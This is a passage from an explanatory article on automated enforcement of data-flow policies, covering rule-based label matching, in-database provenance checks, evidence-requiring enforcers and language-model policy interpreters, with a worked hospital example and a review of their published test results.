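# Automated decisions about data flows: when they are acceptable without human review, and how to audit them

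## Data flows, policy decisions and the people who review them

A data flow is a movement of data from a source to a recipient, for a purpose and under conditions. Examples are a clinic sending a blood result to a family doctor and a program copying a table from one data centre to another. For a long time, people decided which data flows to permit. Many organisations now use an automated enforcer, which is software that answers each request for a data flow and puts the answer into effect. Each answer is called a policy decision, and often no person reviews it.

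The definition also needs a subject, the person whom the data describe. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed from 2004 onwards, describes every flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and conditions, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle". Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, count permitted uses and consent among those conditions. Computer systems often handle purpose separately. In purpose-based access control, the owner attaches allowed and prohibited purposes to the data (reviewed briefly in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, 2026).

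No single element settles whether a flow is proper. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) says that changing even one element makes a different flow, which needs its own justification. For example, a blood test result may be sent to the patient's doctor but not to their employer. Bailie and Gong also point out a weakness in the theory, since its conditions often exist only in roles, habits and tacit understandings. People can work with unwritten conditions, but somebody has to write them down before software can apply them.

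### The hospital's request

In an invented example, a hospital holds records of 12,000 patients, all of whom consented to non-commercial cancer research. An analyst at a drug company that partners with the hospital asks to copy a table of these records to a cloud region (a cloud provider's group of data centres) in another country. The source is the hospital, the subjects are the patients, and the recipient is the analyst and, through the analyst, the company. The stated purpose is cancer research. The conditions are the patients' consent, the hospital's own rules and the law on sending health data abroad.

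It is unclear whether work with a drug company counts as non-commercial. The company is plainly a commercial organisation, but that does not settle whether a cancer study with a hospital is a commercial use, and the consent form does not cover this.

In biomedical research, a data access committee usually decides requests to use controlled research data. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili et al., 2021) reports that some committees read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. The readings also shift over time, so a later use can depart from what participants agreed to.

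Their paper presents a partial remedy, the Data Use Ontology, a vocabulary of 25 terms (as of 2021) that custodians attach to datasets as data labels, meaning machine-readable information, in this case about permitted uses. The European Genome-phenome Archive's list of these terms, *Data Use Ontology*, distinguishes the two readings. The label NPU restricts data to not-for-profit organisations, NCU restricts them to not-for-profit use, and NPUNCU does both. Under NPU the company's status rules out the analyst's request, whereas under NCU only the purpose matters. The consent form fits NCU better, since it applies "non-commercial" to the research and not to the researcher, but many patients may have taken it as a promise that no drug company would get their records.

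NCU wouldn't settle the question either. Two statements in the University of Leicester's *Examples of DUC profiles*, guidance for another labelling scheme, come close to the hospital's case. A commercial entity may use the data for non-profit purposes, for instance in a project with a university, but not where the use generates a profit. This rule is clearer, but it still leaves open what happens if the company, years later, sells a drug that the joint study helped it find.

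*Webinar report* (Schultz, Agamah and colleagues, 2023) describes a real dispute of this kind in H3Africa, a consortium for genomic research in Africa. Researchers used data from African participants to design genotyping arrays, which are chips that read genetic variants. Companies manufactured the arrays and sold them at cost, but the consortium still debated for more than two years what sharing with commercial entities meant. For old consent forms that don't mention companies, webinar participants proposed that ethics committees decide case by case, which in effect means keeping human review.

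The destination of the data is a further difficulty, because the Leicester examples set separate conditions for which law governs the data and where the data may be. One profile requires compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and also forbids any use outside France. A hospital could therefore comply with the law on transfers abroad and still break a promise about location.

### From request to answer

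Computer systems commonly use two components to control a data flow. The enforcement point sits where the data would pass, requests a decision, and then allows or blocks the data. The policy decision point evaluates the request against the policy and returns the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard format for these requests and decisions, so that components from different suppliers can work together.

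When the analyst starts the copy, the enforcement point in the hospital's data platform holds the job and sends a query. In the standard format, a query names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add a context. The subject is whoever is asking, so here it is the analyst and not the patients. The action is to copy, the resource is the table with its labels, and the context can carry the stated purpose and the destination. The analyst supplies the purpose, and nothing in the exchange proves it. Because the context is optional, a query that omits both purpose and destination is still well formed, so a policy that depends on them has to require them.

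The policy decision point then applies the policy, through fixed rules or with the help of a language model, and returns one of four answers:

- Allow: the copy runs as the analyst requested it.
- Allow with conditions: the copy runs, but only after software has removed names and birth dates, say, or only into a secure environment that the hospital controls.
- Deny: the enforcement point blocks the copy.
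- Send to a person: the copy waits while the data access committee looks at the request. This is escalation.

Allowing a data flow under certain conditions is often a useful compromise. Bailie and Gong describe how statistical offices let registered users download some files. The offices have no direct control over how users store or share these files, so they include only coarse data. In a data enclave, by contrast, vetted researchers work on detailed records under supervision and take out only results that have been checked. The hospital could offer the analyst a similar arrangement.

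Working systems return different sets of decisions. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studies a decision point for AI agents, programs that act through other software, which returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. In *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) describe a controller they built, which returns APPROVE, DENY or CONDITIONAL. In the standard of Gazitt and colleagues, the decision is only true or false, and an accompanying object contains any obligations or reasons. An enforcement point that doesn't understand this object may reject the decision, but the standard doesn't require it to. This is a gap, because a component that reads "true" and ignores the object turns "remove the names first" into a plain allow.

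Sometimes no answer comes because a server has crashed or a connection has dropped. The enforcement point then either blocks the flow (fails closed) or lets it run (fails open). In the product Shaw tested, the customer organisation chooses between these in advance, and the default is to fail open with an alert.

### Wrong allows and wrong denies

An automated enforcer can make two kinds of error. A wrong allow permits a flow that the policy forbids, and a wrong deny blocks a flow that the policy permits. Either kind is easy to reduce if the other doesn't matter.

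*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) illustrates this with four requests for a customer's home address. Two come during a chat about laptops, one from another shopper and one from a shopper who works for a courier firm. The other two come after a purchase, from the retailer's marketing team and its delivery team. Only the delivery team should get the address. A customer who refuses all four requests is right about three of them but never receives the parcel. A single accuracy figure can hide such a failure, so it helps that Al Mandalawi and colleagues report false approvals separately from overall agreement with the correct decision.

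In the hospital, the two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice and repair. A wrong deny delays a study, and the analyst will complain and ask again. A wrong allow sends 12,000 records to a company in another country. The hospital can request deletion, but it can't undo what people there have already read or computed, and the patients, who would have reason to complain, don't know their records were sent.

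Both terms apply only when the policy's meaning is settled. Until the hospital decides what "non-commercial" covers, nobody can judge whether allowing or denying this request is right, however thoroughly they test the software.

### Where people act

People make most of the choices that determine the answer well before the analyst's request arrives. They write the policy and label the data. For older datasets, labelling means retrospectively translating consent forms into standard terms, and Lawson and colleagues warn that different people may translate the same conditions differently. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes DUOS, a Broad Institute platform where researchers also label their own requests. An algorithm compares these labels with the dataset's and tries to reproduce the decision a committee would make. People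 also set the thresholds, such as the number of records above which a request must go to the committee. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats an AI agent's autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool.

Human review means that a person with the authority and information to change an individual decision examines it. This can happen before the data flow (prior review), after it (later review), at both points or not at all.

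People can decide every request, as in a traditional data access committee, but this is slow. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 35 members of data access committees around the world. It found that 58% said their committee needs at least two weeks for a request, and 27% said about a month or more. Incomplete forms were the most common cause of delay, but 29% named disagreement among members over what the data-sharing terms mean. A committee gives people a place to argue about the ambiguity in the hospital's consent form but doesn't remove it.

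Alternatively, a person may decide only the requests that the software escalates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists sensitive data, an irreversible operation and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers. The hospital's request would meet at least the first two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that having people approve every action an AI agent takes is already showing strain, and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to reviewers. This arrangement works only if the triggers catch the right requests. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand unusual cases to people, since most can't assess their own limits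 accurately. This is a problem for triggers that rely on the software's own confidence, but much less so for a trigger such as "the destination is abroad", which anyone can check.

A person may review decisions afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this asynchronous oversight, a periodic reading of logs or audits. In its study, tutors read records of chats between students and an AI system and gave feedback on the answers. A privacy officer at the hospital could review the data flows allowed last month in the same way and correct a bad rule before it did more damage, but the copied data would already have left the hospital.

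Sometimes nobody reviews individual decisions, but staff may still watch the totals for changes such as a sudden rise in copies to one country. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes a reviewer who checks each output before it takes effect from a supervisor who monitors aggregate behaviour.

One hospital can use all four arrangements for different data. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to risk and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is low. Committee members seem to take a similar view. When Lawson and colleagues asked in their survey about approval or rejection without human review, 29% were interested in it for data open to general research and 14% for data limited to one disease, like the hospital's. The survey also found that 46% were interested but unsure of the technicalities,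 and 23% were not interested. These figures are rough because there were only 35 respondents, some of them from a working group that three of the researchers lead.

"No human review" means that no person examined a particular policy decision, before or after the flow. People still wrote the rule and chose the label that the decision relied on, and one of them may be watching the totals. The opposite mistake, treating any human involvement as review, is at least as common. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in every decision from an overseer who can intervene without taking part in each one. It argues that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judgement is a necessary link but not an overseer. The law has its own tests for when a person's involvement counts.

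### Decisions about data and decisions about people

A policy decision about a data flow determines where data may go. Laws on automated decisions mostly cover decisions about what happens to a person, such as credit refusals, but the two kinds of decision are not always separate.

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) describes chains in which one system's automated decision becomes input data for the next system, often in another organisation. In most cases nobody can follow the data once they cross such a boundary. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly allows a table of patient data to be copied to a drug company, which passes it to a firm that sells risk scores. An insurer's software then uses a score to refuse a former patient cover, and the patient learns only of the refusal. Wrongly blocking a data flow can do similar harm. If software blocks an updated payment record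 on its way to a lender, the lender may refuse a loan because its data are out of date.

The request itself doesn't show how much harm could follow, since that depends on what recipients do later. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* acknowledges that, under its own mechanism, permission for one bounded action doesn't prove that every later use of the data keeps to the purpose. A decision about a data flow can also cause harm without any later use of the data. If software refuses to send a patient's record to the clinic where she is about to have surgery, that decision affects her as directly as a refused loan would.

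A policy decision that no person examined raises two questions. The first is whether it was appropriate to leave the decision to software. The second is whether the decision is retraceable, meaning that a third party can establish from the records what was decided, which inputs and which rule led to it, and on whose authority. A decision can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Shaw gives the example of an AI agent that asks to refund 450 dollars, receives permission and pays, moments before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The refund may have been entirely proper, but an auditor will find no record of who authorised it. Conversely, the hospital could keep a flawless record of having allowed the copy under a reading of "non-commercial" that its patients would never have accepted.

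## Enforcers that apply fixed rules

A deterministic enforcer always gives the same answer to the same request under the same policy and stored data. People write the conditions in advance, and the software checks each request against them, using a fixed order of precedence when several apply. Its mistakes are fairly easy to trace because they come from the rule, the labels, what the requester declared, or a bug. Some enforcers compare labels and decide about a whole dataset, while others work inside the database and check each row of a result before anyone sees it.

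### Matching labels on research data

The Data Use Ontology (DUO) comes from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international consortium that develops standards for sharing genomic data. Its permission terms specify the kind of research a dataset is open to. Its modifier terms add a limit or a duty, such as a ban on use outside one region or a requirement for ethics approval. The main permissions form a hierarchy. General research use (GRU) is the widest, health, medical or biomedical research (HMB) is a subclass of it, and disease-specific research (DS) is a subclass of HMB. DUO doesn't list diseases, so a DS label also needs a disease code from a separate catalogue.

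The Broad Institute's Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) matches a request to a dataset if the requested purpose is the same as the dataset's permission or lies below it in the hierarchy. If a dataset is labeled GRU (general research use) and a researcher asks to use it for biomedical research, the algorithm suggests approval, because people who agreed to any research also agreed to biomedical research. If a dataset is labeled HMB (health, medical or biomedical research) and the request is for general research, there is no match, because the project could have nothing to do with health. A researcher whose project is biomedical would have to narrow the request and try again.

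Modifiers need more than this subclass rule. *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for health-data sharing* reports that the published material gives little guidance on how matching should work, and proposes a procedure that spells out each DUO term as explicit permissions, prohibitions and duties. The software checks the prohibitions first and denies the request if any of them applies. It then checks the permissions, and the request must satisfy all of them. To satisfy a permission, the request has to lie wholly inside what the permission covers, whereas a prohibition applies as soon as the two overlap. Most of the paper's worked examples appear here in plain words:

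| Condition on the dataset | Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use permitted in Europe | Use in Spain | Allow | Spain is inside Europe |
| Use permitted in Spain | Use in Europe | Deny | Most of Europe is outside Spain |
| Use prohibited in Spain | Use in Europe | Deny | Europe includes Spain |
| Use prohibited in the UK | Use in Spain | Allow | The two don't overlap |
| Biomedical research permitted | Cancer research | Allow | Cancer research is biomedical |
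| Cancer research prohibited | Biomedical research | Deny | The project might study cancer |

The answers about places depend on the paper's own interpretation, because DUO defines how broader and narrower terms compare for purposes but not for locations, users or projects. Another system could use the same labels and answer the questions about Spain differently.

### The hospital's request under different labels

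Suppose the hospital gives its table the label DS with the code for cancer, and the label NCU for non-commercial use. The analyst declares a cancer study with a non-commercial purpose. The NCU label prohibits any purpose other than non-commercial use, so it doesn't block the request. Both permissions match, and the software allows the request. The recipient is a drug company and the copy would go abroad, but neither label covers those facts, so the software doesn't check them.

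If the dataset carries NPU (not-for-profit organisations only) or NPUNCU (both limits) instead of NCU, the software denies the request at the first check because the company is for-profit. The paper's version of NPUNCU shows why both checks are necessary. One prohibition covers companies with a non-commercial purpose, and another covers non-profit bodies with a commercial purpose. Neither covers a company with an openly commercial purpose, so only the permission check stops it.

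A geographical label that limits use to the hospital's own country would block the copy whatever its purpose. Without that label, the destination does not affect the match. A transfer that the enforcer allows may still be unlawful. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* explains that DUO represents what participants consented to and does not cover the GDPR or other law, so the hospital would need a separate rule for transfers abroad.

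### How well DUOS agrees with committees

Label matching is only useful if the labels fit real consent forms. In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) translated 3,575 use limits from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database of genomic studies into DUO labels by hand. Five experts on data access committees helped with the unclear ones. DUO could express 93% of the limits fully and another 3% in part. Most of the 112 it could not express (about 3%) named an area of research, such as the human microbiome, or a loose family of conditions, such as craniofacial disorders, for which the disease catalogue had no single entry.

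Adoption is harder to judge. In their 2021 paper on the ontology, Lawson and colleagues counted over 200,000 datasets with DUO labels, but 203,900 of these belonged to a Japanese biobank network that treats each sample as a dataset. The other custodians had about 2,500 in total.

In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021), the developers of DUOS tested whether its algorithm reaches the same decisions as a committee. They could express 118 of 123 use limits and all 52 research proposals in DUO terms, and the algorithm agreed with the committee's manual review in every case. *Leveraging Algorithms* gives the number of compared requests as 51.

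This is a good result, but the sample is small. The requests concerned "selected datasets" from the Broad Institute's own repository, and the abstract gives no criterion for choosing them, so the requests can't be taken as representative of everything that committees receive. Even in a random sample, 51 agreements out of 51 would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence. Australian BioCommons' *DAC management*, an overview of tools for committees, gives a more modest figure of over 90% agreement in testing.

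An algorithm can agree with a committee and still be wrong. Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* observes that fear of liability leads committees to share too little when the terms are uncertain. An algorithm that reproduces such decisions also reproduces their wrong denials. A single agreement figure doesn't separate approvals from refusals, and a run of easy approvals wouldn't show whether the algorithm approves requests it should refuse. The evaluators also put the proposals into DUO terms themselves, whereas in normal use this is done by the applicants, who have an interest in the outcome.

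The DUOS algorithm suggested an answer, and the committee decided. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reported in December 2023 that four NIH committees had tested the platform, which it describes as semi-automated. In August 2025 the platform's home page, the Broad Institute's *Broad Data Use Oversight System*, still presented it as a tool committees use to manage requests. In the NIH comparison, Lawson and colleagues planned to automate decisions gradually, starting with GRU datasets because these have the fewest restrictions. That order seems sensible, since a GRU label leaves the least to interpret. But the 51 agreements don't show what happens once no committee reviews the algorithm's answers and applicants learn which terms bring approval.

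### Enforcement inside the database

Label matching treats a dataset as a unit, so an analyst gets the whole table or nothing. But many policies govern what someone does with the data. A hospital might let a drug company see the average age of its cancer patients by district but not the age of any one patient. Ordinary access control can't express this rule because it only determines who may read a table.

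Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, present a system that can. It relies on provenance, which for each row of a result shows the stored rows it came from and how the database combined them. If a district has 40 patients, its average comes from 40 stored rows. If it has only one patient, the "average" is that patient's age. In the system's policy language, the hospital could write:

```
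SOURCE Patients
CONSTRAINT COUNT(distinct Patients.id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The first line applies the policy to every query that reads the patient table. The second requires each row of the result to draw on data from at least ten different patients. The third removes any row that fails this requirement; with KILL instead of REMOVE, the database would cancel the entire query. A policy can also call a custom function, for example to report violations to a monitoring dashboard.

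A layer of software called Passant enforces the policy by rewriting each query before the database runs it. The analyst might send this:

```
SELECT district, AVG(age)
FROM Patients
GROUP BY district
```

The database would then run something equivalent to this:

```
SELECT district, avg_age
FROM (SELECT district, AVG(age) AS avg_age,
             COUNT(DISTINCT id) AS n
      FROM Patients
      GROUP BY district) AS t
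WHERE n >= 10
```

The rewritten query counts the patients in each district while it computes the averages, drops districts with fewer than ten, and leaves the count out of the result. If the analyst tries to copy the table, each row of the copy comes from one patient, so the policy removes every row. In effect, the hospital allows the data flow only for group figures.

A database can run the same query in several ways, which makes policies harder to define. Suppose a patient's record *t* joins with two tissue samples, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Depending on the order of operations, the provenance of the total is *t*·*s*₁ + *t*·*s*₂ or *t*·(*s*₁ + *s*₂). A product means the result needed both rows, and a sum means it drew on several. The two expressions are equal, but the first contains four symbols and the second contains three. A policy that counted symbols could therefore allow or block the same query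 depending on an order of operations the analyst never sees. The system instead evaluates policies on the fully expanded form, a list of products, which is the same however the database runs the query.

Recording full provenance can slow a query by a factor of up to 10,000. Passant avoids most of this slowdown because it computes only the figures a policy needs, such as the count above. Summers and Wu measured the overhead on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, using five database engines and a policy that removed no rows, which should cause the most overhead. The average was close to zero. In a more detailed test on the engine DuckDB, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query except one. That query tests whether a matching row exists, and Passant has to rewrite it as an inner join, which combines all the matching rows. Adding more policies need not add much overhead either. If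 a million people each set a minimum group size, the software has to enforce only the largest.

These results are mainly about speed. Summers and Wu also ran a smaller test of correctness, using 1,000 updates to records that had to pass through fixed stages. About 30% of the updates were forbidden. Passant stopped all the forbidden updates and let the others through. GPT-5.2, a language model that received the rules in its prompt, did the same but was about a hundred times slower. Passant also has gaps in coverage. For instance, it doesn't yet handle queries that subtract one set of rows from another.

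### Requiring evidence and escalating unknown cases

Neither mechanism asks the analyst to prove anything. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, propose an enforcer for AI agents that does. Each request contains the requester's identity, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the time and supporting documents. Each rule leads to allow, review or deny, and may require particular kinds of evidence. The enforcer combines the matching rules as follows:

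1. If any matching rule leads to deny, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any matching rule leads to review, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches at all, the request goes to a person.
3. Otherwise, the answer is allow.

For the analyst's request, the hospital could require an ethics approval and a signed agreement with the company. Each requirement needs an accepted document of the right type, so ten weaker documents wouldn't replace a missing approval. The hospital could also send every request from a company to the committee, even when the paperwork is complete. If nobody had foreseen copies to a foreign cloud region, the request would go to a person, because the enforcer never allows a request that no rule covers.

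The enforcer decides whether to accept a document partly by using a statistical score for its authority, freshness, signature and similar features. A model trained on synthetic data produces this score, so the deterministic enforcer has a learned component. With a fixed model and threshold, the enforcer still gives the same answer each time for the same document, but the score is poorly calibrated, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability.

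The first test of the design used 60,000 synthetic cases. The enforcer decided 98.9% of them correctly and wrongly allowed none. That result mostly shows that the software works as designed, since the test's answer key follows the same principles as the enforcer. The tests with individual safeguards switched off were more informative. The enforcer wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the evidence check, and 12.8% without the rule that sends unknown requests to a person.

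A second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one: 80 allow, 20 review and 50 deny. The enforcer matched them in 120 cases, or 80%, and again wrongly allowed none. It sent the other 30 to a person although both annotators would have allowed them, so it escalated more than a third of the 80 requests it should have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out that reviewers who get too many needless cases may start to approve requests mechanically, which would undo some of the safety that escalation was meant to provide.

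Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, also scored 80% with equivalent rules, and all their errors were of the same kind. The errors apparently came from the rules, which were more cautious than the annotators, rather than from the software. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the annotators in 97.3% of the scenarios and also made no wrong allows. But an allow would have been wrong in only 70 scenarios, which is too few to show that any of these systems has a very low rate of wrong allows.

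### What fixed rules can't settle

Fixed rules give correct decisions only if the data is labelled correctly. GA4GH's *Automating access to human genomics datasets* reports that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, had so far labelled nearly 300 cancer datasets, a third of its archive. The restrictions on the remaining datasets were in free text, which staff had to read carefully to choose the right terms. Some consent forms have no exact equivalent in DUO. If participants agreed only to research on craniofacial disorders, a label for all biomedical research would allow uses they had not agreed to, and a label for one such disorder would deny uses they had agreed to.

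Missing labels are dangerous in a different way, because a matching algorithm can treat the absence of a label as permission. If the hospital promised its patients that their data would stay in the country but nobody added the geographical label, the software may allow the copy. The labelling process can have the same weakness. Lawson and colleagues suggest that NIH could ask institutions to confirm the labels of older datasets, and mention an earlier exercise of this kind for summary results. If an institution didn't reply in time, its results were open to everyone by default.

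A further problem is that researchers describe their own purposes. Under NIH's *Data Use Certification Agreement*, they and their institutions promise to respect the limits on the data. DUOS also lets an institution authorise its researchers in advance. This helps establish who is asking and gives the custodian someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't establish what the researcher will do. The analyst might describe the project honestly and be moved to a commercial one six months later. VeriWeave Govern requires documents, which makes a false claim more difficult, but a genuine ethics approval only shows what the researchers planned.

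Vague terms such as "non-commercial" don't become clear when someone turns them into code. Lawson and colleagues give the example of permission to study "a disease and related conditions", which committees interpret inconsistently. Whoever writes the rule has to choose a reading, and the software applies it to every request. This removes the inconsistency, which is part of the fairness argument for automation, but if the reading is wrong, every decision that depends on it is wrong too. If a term remains in dispute, it is probably better for the rule to send the request to a person.

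Even a clear rule can be written down incorrectly. One of Summers and Wu's examples enforces a US tax rule that lets a business deduct at most 50% of the cost of a meal. The basic version accepts an expense if the deduction is at most 50% or the category isn't a meal. A variant for messy categories asks a language model whether the item is a meal but, as printed, accepts the expense if the model answers yes. This variant would accept a fully deducted steak dinner and reject a fully deducted printer. A deterministic enforcer would make this mistake every time, but a few test cases would reveal it.

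Rules can also conflict. All three systems have an order of precedence, so they always produce an answer, but the order doesn't show which rule should prevail. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the database approach, gives an example of two policies that can conflict. A US education law requires schools to report results separately by ethnicity, so one policy cancels any query that mixes ethnic groups in a single figure. Another policy, for public reports, removes figures based on fewer than three people. If a school has two pupils from one ethnic group, the second policy removes their separate result and the first forbids combining it with another group's. The software enforces both policies correctly but leaves the two pupils out of the statistics, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

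The hardest problem is that several permitted data flows can together reveal what the policy was meant to protect. Suppose the analyst asks for the average age of the cancer patients in a district and gets 60, based on 11 people. A second query leaves out one village, where only one of the patients lives, and returns an average of 58 for the other 10. Both groups meet the minimum size of ten. But the ages add up to 660 with that patient and 580 without, so the patient is 80 years old.

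Passant checks each query separately, and Summers and Wu leave policies that span several queries to future work. An older system, DataLawyer, allows policies that refer to the provenance of other queries, but according to Summers and Wu it more than doubles the running time of every query. Even DataLawyer would cover only the queries that pass through the hospital's own database. If the company had already bought pharmacy records from the same district, it could combine them with the hospital's figures on its own computers, outside the enforcer's control.

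## Enforcers that use a language model to interpret policy

People write consent forms, contracts, privacy laws and descriptions of research projects in prose. Fixed rules can't use these until somebody turns them into labels and conditions, but a language model can process the original text. The organisation gives the model the policy, a description of the data and the request, and the model returns a decision with reasons. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls this policy-as-prompt (a prompt is the text a model receives) and contrasts it with policy-as-code, where a program contains the policy.

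Al Mandalawi and colleagues argue that fixed rules are brittle when policies interact or a requester's intent is unclear, which describes the hospital's problem well. A language model can interpret "non-commercial", but it may interpret it differently next month, and nobody can work out its answer in advance by reading the policy.

### Six stages and ten gates

The controller that Al Mandalawi and colleagues built uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model receives policy text and metadata, such as a table's columns and sensitivity labels, but never the records themselves. It can therefore wrongly permit a copy, but it can't leak a patient's record in its own answer. Each request goes through six stages:

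1. Context: extract the purpose, how long the requester will keep the data and with whom they will share it.
2. User: check the requester's identity, role and clearance, and whether the request breaks a separation of duties.
3. Data: look up the sensitivity labels, and check whether harmless columns become sensitive in combination.
4. Purpose: decide whether the requester has a legitimate need for these data.
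5. Compliance: find the laws and internal policies that apply.
6. Decision: weigh the findings and return approve, deny or conditional, with reasons and any controls.

Before the last stage, the software checks ten fixed conditions, called gates, and denies the request if any of them is met, whatever the model would have output. Examples are a request without a stated purpose, external sharing without an agreement, and a cross-border transfer that the data protection officer hasn't approved.

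If no gate applies but the case is still uncertain, the controller returns "conditional" when it can identify controls that would reduce the risk. Otherwise it denies the request and adds a note to escalate it. It also denies requests when it finds no relevant policy or when the model service fails. Because the controller has no separate decision for sending a request to a person, an escalated request first appears as a denial.

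In the hospital's case, the early stages should identify the purpose (cancer research), the recipient (the drug company) and a destination abroad. Suppose the hospital has an agreement with the company, but its data protection officer, who oversees compliance with privacy law, hasn't approved the transfer. The cross-border gate then denies the request, and the analyst can get the approval and try again.

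The published design is not entirely consistent on this point. In a worked example, an analyst asks for customer transactions to train a model, and the controller returns a conditional decision that requires replacing identifying details with codes and getting the officer's approval before any export. According to the list of gates, the request should be denied if either safeguard is missing. The inconsistency matters for the enforcement point because a conditional decision is safe only if something holds the copy until the officer approves the export.

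Suppose all the paperwork is in order. No gate covers the meaning of "non-commercial", so the decision depends on how the model interprets it. If the model is uncertain, the controller may return "conditional" and require the hospital to remove the patients' names. That would protect the patients' privacy but wouldn't settle whether the study is commercial, so the controller would be allowing a use the patients may not have consented to. The hospital could prevent this by adding a gate that sends disputed consent terms to the data access committee.

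### Fourteen test cases

Al Mandalawi and colleagues tested the controller on 14 invented cases with known correct answers. Without the gates, the model got 10 right. In three of its four errors, it gave conditional approval when it should have denied the request: a vague request for customer data, a request for profit figures from someone without clearance, and a third-party share without an agreement. Each of these errors matches a gate, so adding the gates corrected all three and raised the score to 13. In the remaining error, the model approved a request unconditionally when it should have set conditions.

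With the gates, the controller made no false approvals, but only five of the cases called for denial. A system that wrongly approved 45% of such requests would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The reported improvement is also hard to interpret because the figures mix two definitions of a false approval. The paper reports that false approvals fell from three to zero, yet it defines a false approval as an outright approval, and the model had not given one in any of the five cases. The three errors were still real, because a conditional answer to a forbidden request wrongly allows it if the requester can meet the conditions.

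Experts judged whether each decision, with its controls, met governance standards. All 14 decisions passed, both before and after the gates, including the four that didn't match the correct answer. The experts also rated the quality of the explanations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. A convincing explanation evidently doesn't guarantee a correct decision, and it may not show what caused the decision either.

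Although the gates are fixed, they also depend on the model, because in the published algorithm the software checks them against the output of the first five stages. If the model overlooks that a cloud region is abroad, the cross-border gate will not trigger. The hospital could avoid this by taking the copy job's destination directly from the enforcement point's query instead of relying on the model to identify it.

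### When the experts are wrong

Governance AI leaves the decision to a person. It compares a request with the relevant policies and gives warnings to the data's owner, who approves or rejects the request. *Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works inside a commercial data marketplace, where it runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models.

In *Automating Data Governance with Generative AI*, Dietz, Wider and Harrer (2025) used a request generator to produce 110 requests for e-commerce and life insurance data, then tested the tool on them. The tool flagged every critical case in which human experts had raised concerns. It also gave 3.6 times as many warnings as the experts, and further review found 80% of them accurate.

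Suppose the experts gave 100 warnings. The tool would then have given 360, of which about 288 were accurate. Even if those included all 100 of the experts' warnings, the experts missed at least 188 valid ones. If Dietz and colleagues had treated the experts' answers as the truth, they would have counted at least 260 of the tool's warnings as false alarms, whereas reviewers judged only about 72 to be inaccurate. The 80% may be somewhat too high, since a reviewer who has just read a plausible warning may be inclined to accept it. Many of the extra warnings could also be about minor points.

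People also change their minds about their own decisions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about which permissions to give phone apps. GPT-4o decided the same requests using each person's stated preferences. The participants then reviewed some of the model's answers, including 611 that differed from their own on whether to allow or deny access. They now agreed with the model in 49% of these cases and disagreed in 42%. They accepted 60% of the answers that were stricter than their own, but only 27% of those that were more permissive. The model's reasoning may have persuaded some of them, but either way their first answers were a poor standard for measuring its accuracy.

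Published tests have similar problems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks for decisions based on written policies. In a tax benchmark, the program that computed the reference answers left out a required step, and correcting it changed 27 of 300 answers. In a benchmark of office tasks, the scoring software gave full marks to replies that stated the right totals but reversed the required decision about the budget. Another benchmark contained 279 groups of identical cases with contradictory labels, so no consistent system could get them all right. A difference of a few points between two enforcers' scores may therefore come from errors in the test.

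### Complete records of wrong decisions

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a system that packages each policy with a version number, the evidence it requires, the triggers for human review and a list of fields for the log. A small language model, Gemma 4 E2B, makes the decision. The researchers tested the system on 600 tasks, using 11 short policies that they wrote or adapted and reference answers from a single expert. The same three researchers built VeriWeave Govern, the rule-based enforcer that requires documents.

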